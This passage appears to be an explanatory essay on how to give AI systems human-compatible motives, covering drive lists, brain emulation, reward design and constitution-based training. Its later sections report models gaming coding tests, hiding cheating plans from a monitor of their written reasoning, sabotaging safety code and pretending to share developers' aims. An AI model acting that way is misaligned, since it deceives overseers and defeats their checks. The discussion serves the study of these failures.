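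Panksepp's seven systems would make a poor final objective for a machine. They leave out hunger, thirst and sleep, and they include rage, which few people would want a machine to satisfy. The list is more reasonable as a starting point, because it can serve as one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. But a machine given the list would still need to learn which drives people want help with.

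In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) add a plan to simulate whole animals, starting with a worm that has 302 neurons and moving on to fruit flies and zebrafish. Researchers could then test whether simulated animals develop something like addiction, and whether an added module prevents it. They admit that many findings in biology and psychology may not replicate, and recommend repeating the most important studies first.

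The most direct biological route would be to copy a human brain in enough detail that the copy had human motives, which nobody would then need to list or understand. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the copy could also inherit aggression and the desire for power. The paper reports that a workshop judged brain emulation potentially the most useful neuroscience-based approach to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

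The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that copying or consulting the brain leaves out most of the body. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of a person's weight and does not detect most of what the other organs regulate. A surgical robot would need information about blood pressure and blood acidity as well as the patient's wish to survive. In an unavoidable crash, a self-driving car might first protect a professor's eyes and hands, but a dancer's knees and spine.

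These are good reasons to teach machines medicine, but weaker reasons to treat the body as having interests of its own. Appetite rises when people lose weight, and if that counts as the body's preference, a machine that served it would help dieters regain the weight. In Miller's own examples, the deciding factor is what the person wants to do, which is to read in the professor's case and to dance in the dancer's.

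### Designing the reward instead of the list

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks which reward functions would produce an AI that cares about people. He does not propose copying human drives into a machine one by one. He complains that hardly anyone studies the question, and estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on choosing the reward, while the rest is about maximising it.

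He uses lying to illustrate the difficulty. Training can punish an AI for lying only when someone detects the lie, so in practice it punishes the AI for getting caught. The AI could learn to avoid lying or to avoid detection, and both would earn the same reward.

Byrnes thinks that human social instincts partly avoid this problem because they respond to thoughts as well as to visible behaviour. A person can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody discovers if their thought assessors predict how a friend would react. *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* therefore recommends studying rewards that depend on what an AI represents internally. Byrnes regards people as proof that some reward functions can lead to compassion.

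Even a well-chosen reward would not determine what the agent ends up wanting. Byrnes gives the example of someone who refuses an addictive drug because they have learned to value other things, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some people with alcoholism change their own rewards to match their values by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer would be alarmed to find an AI rewriting its reward function for the same reason.

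### Learning from text and written principles

Language models offer a way to avoid spelling out human drives. A model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and this training data describes hunger, grief, jealousy and family pets in countless contexts. The model can infer from it that people rarely want to eat their cats, for example, without being given Panksepp's list.

This does not refute complexity of value, because Yudkowsky's claim is about an AI that gets no further information from people. Text supplies the information he thought a programmer could not write by hand. It also contains many of the shared assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour. People write down why they did things, which of their actions they regret, and what they think of other people's excuses.

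Developers then train the model to act on some of this knowledge. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards answers that the second program scores highly. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a variant that relies on written principles, which it calls a constitution. The model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and an AI judge uses them to compare answers. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 explains the reasons for good conduct at length and includes only a few absolute prohibitions.

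Written principles work only because the model already understands words such as "honest" and "harm". A paragraph about kindness would be useless to the simulated agents that learned to walk towards food, but a language model can interpret it using what people have written about kindness. This fits Millidge's view that people learn their values largely through language, and it makes a hand-written catalogue of drives seem unnecessary.

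Asterisk concedes that if language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little bearing on AI safety. Byrnes expects developers to return to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. At the end of 2026 the strongest models are still language models, so the change he predicted has not happened. But reinforcement learning is now a larger part of their training, and Byrnes says his argument about lying applies to any language model whose abilities come mostly from it.

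### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A system can know what people want without having any tendency to provide it. A swindler, for example, may understand a victim's loneliness very well. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that gives good moral answers may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. Human feedback doesn't remove this worry, because raters score only the behavior they see. Sennesh and Ramstead object that human feedback merely delegates evaluation to the raters, whose scores may not carry over to situations outside the training data.

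Reinforcement learning agents have a long record of earning the reward without doing the task. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent got a high score by driving in circles and crashing instead of following the course. The agent had no information about what its designers wanted, so its failure does not show what a system with that information would do.

Language models are the better test because they can usually explain what a programmer wants. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model in training had learned to pass coding tests without solving the problems, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. When the researchers penalised the model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing them down.

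This result suggests a risk for Byrnes's proposal too, since a reward that depends on an AI's thoughts may teach the AI to hide them. The OpenAI researchers monitored only the model's written reasoning. Signals from inside the network might be harder to disguise, but training against those signals would also push the model to disguise them.

Anthropic researchers found in November 2025 that learning such cheating can lead a model to other bad behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. It learned to cheat, and in separate evaluations it sabotaged code meant for safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly disappeared.

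Both sides of the argument can use this experiment. It shows that a faulty reward can change a model's conduct well beyond the task, even though the model was trained on a great deal of text about honesty. It also shows that a reward's effect depends on what the model has learned from language, because one sentence permitting the cheating changed what the cheating led to. The training tasks were deliberately vulnerable to cheating, so the results don't show how often the models that people use in late 2026 behave this way.

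Developers therefore have little need to spell out hunger or loneliness for a model to understand them. They still have to choose what training rewards, and the study of drives may help with that choice. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent that could observe its partner's hunger did not help until that hunger affected its own reward. Researchers could run a similar comparison with language models. They could give two copies of a model the same written principles, reward one for answers that raters like and the other for how well users are doing a month later, then test which copy cheats less on tasks where nothing suggests that anyone will check.
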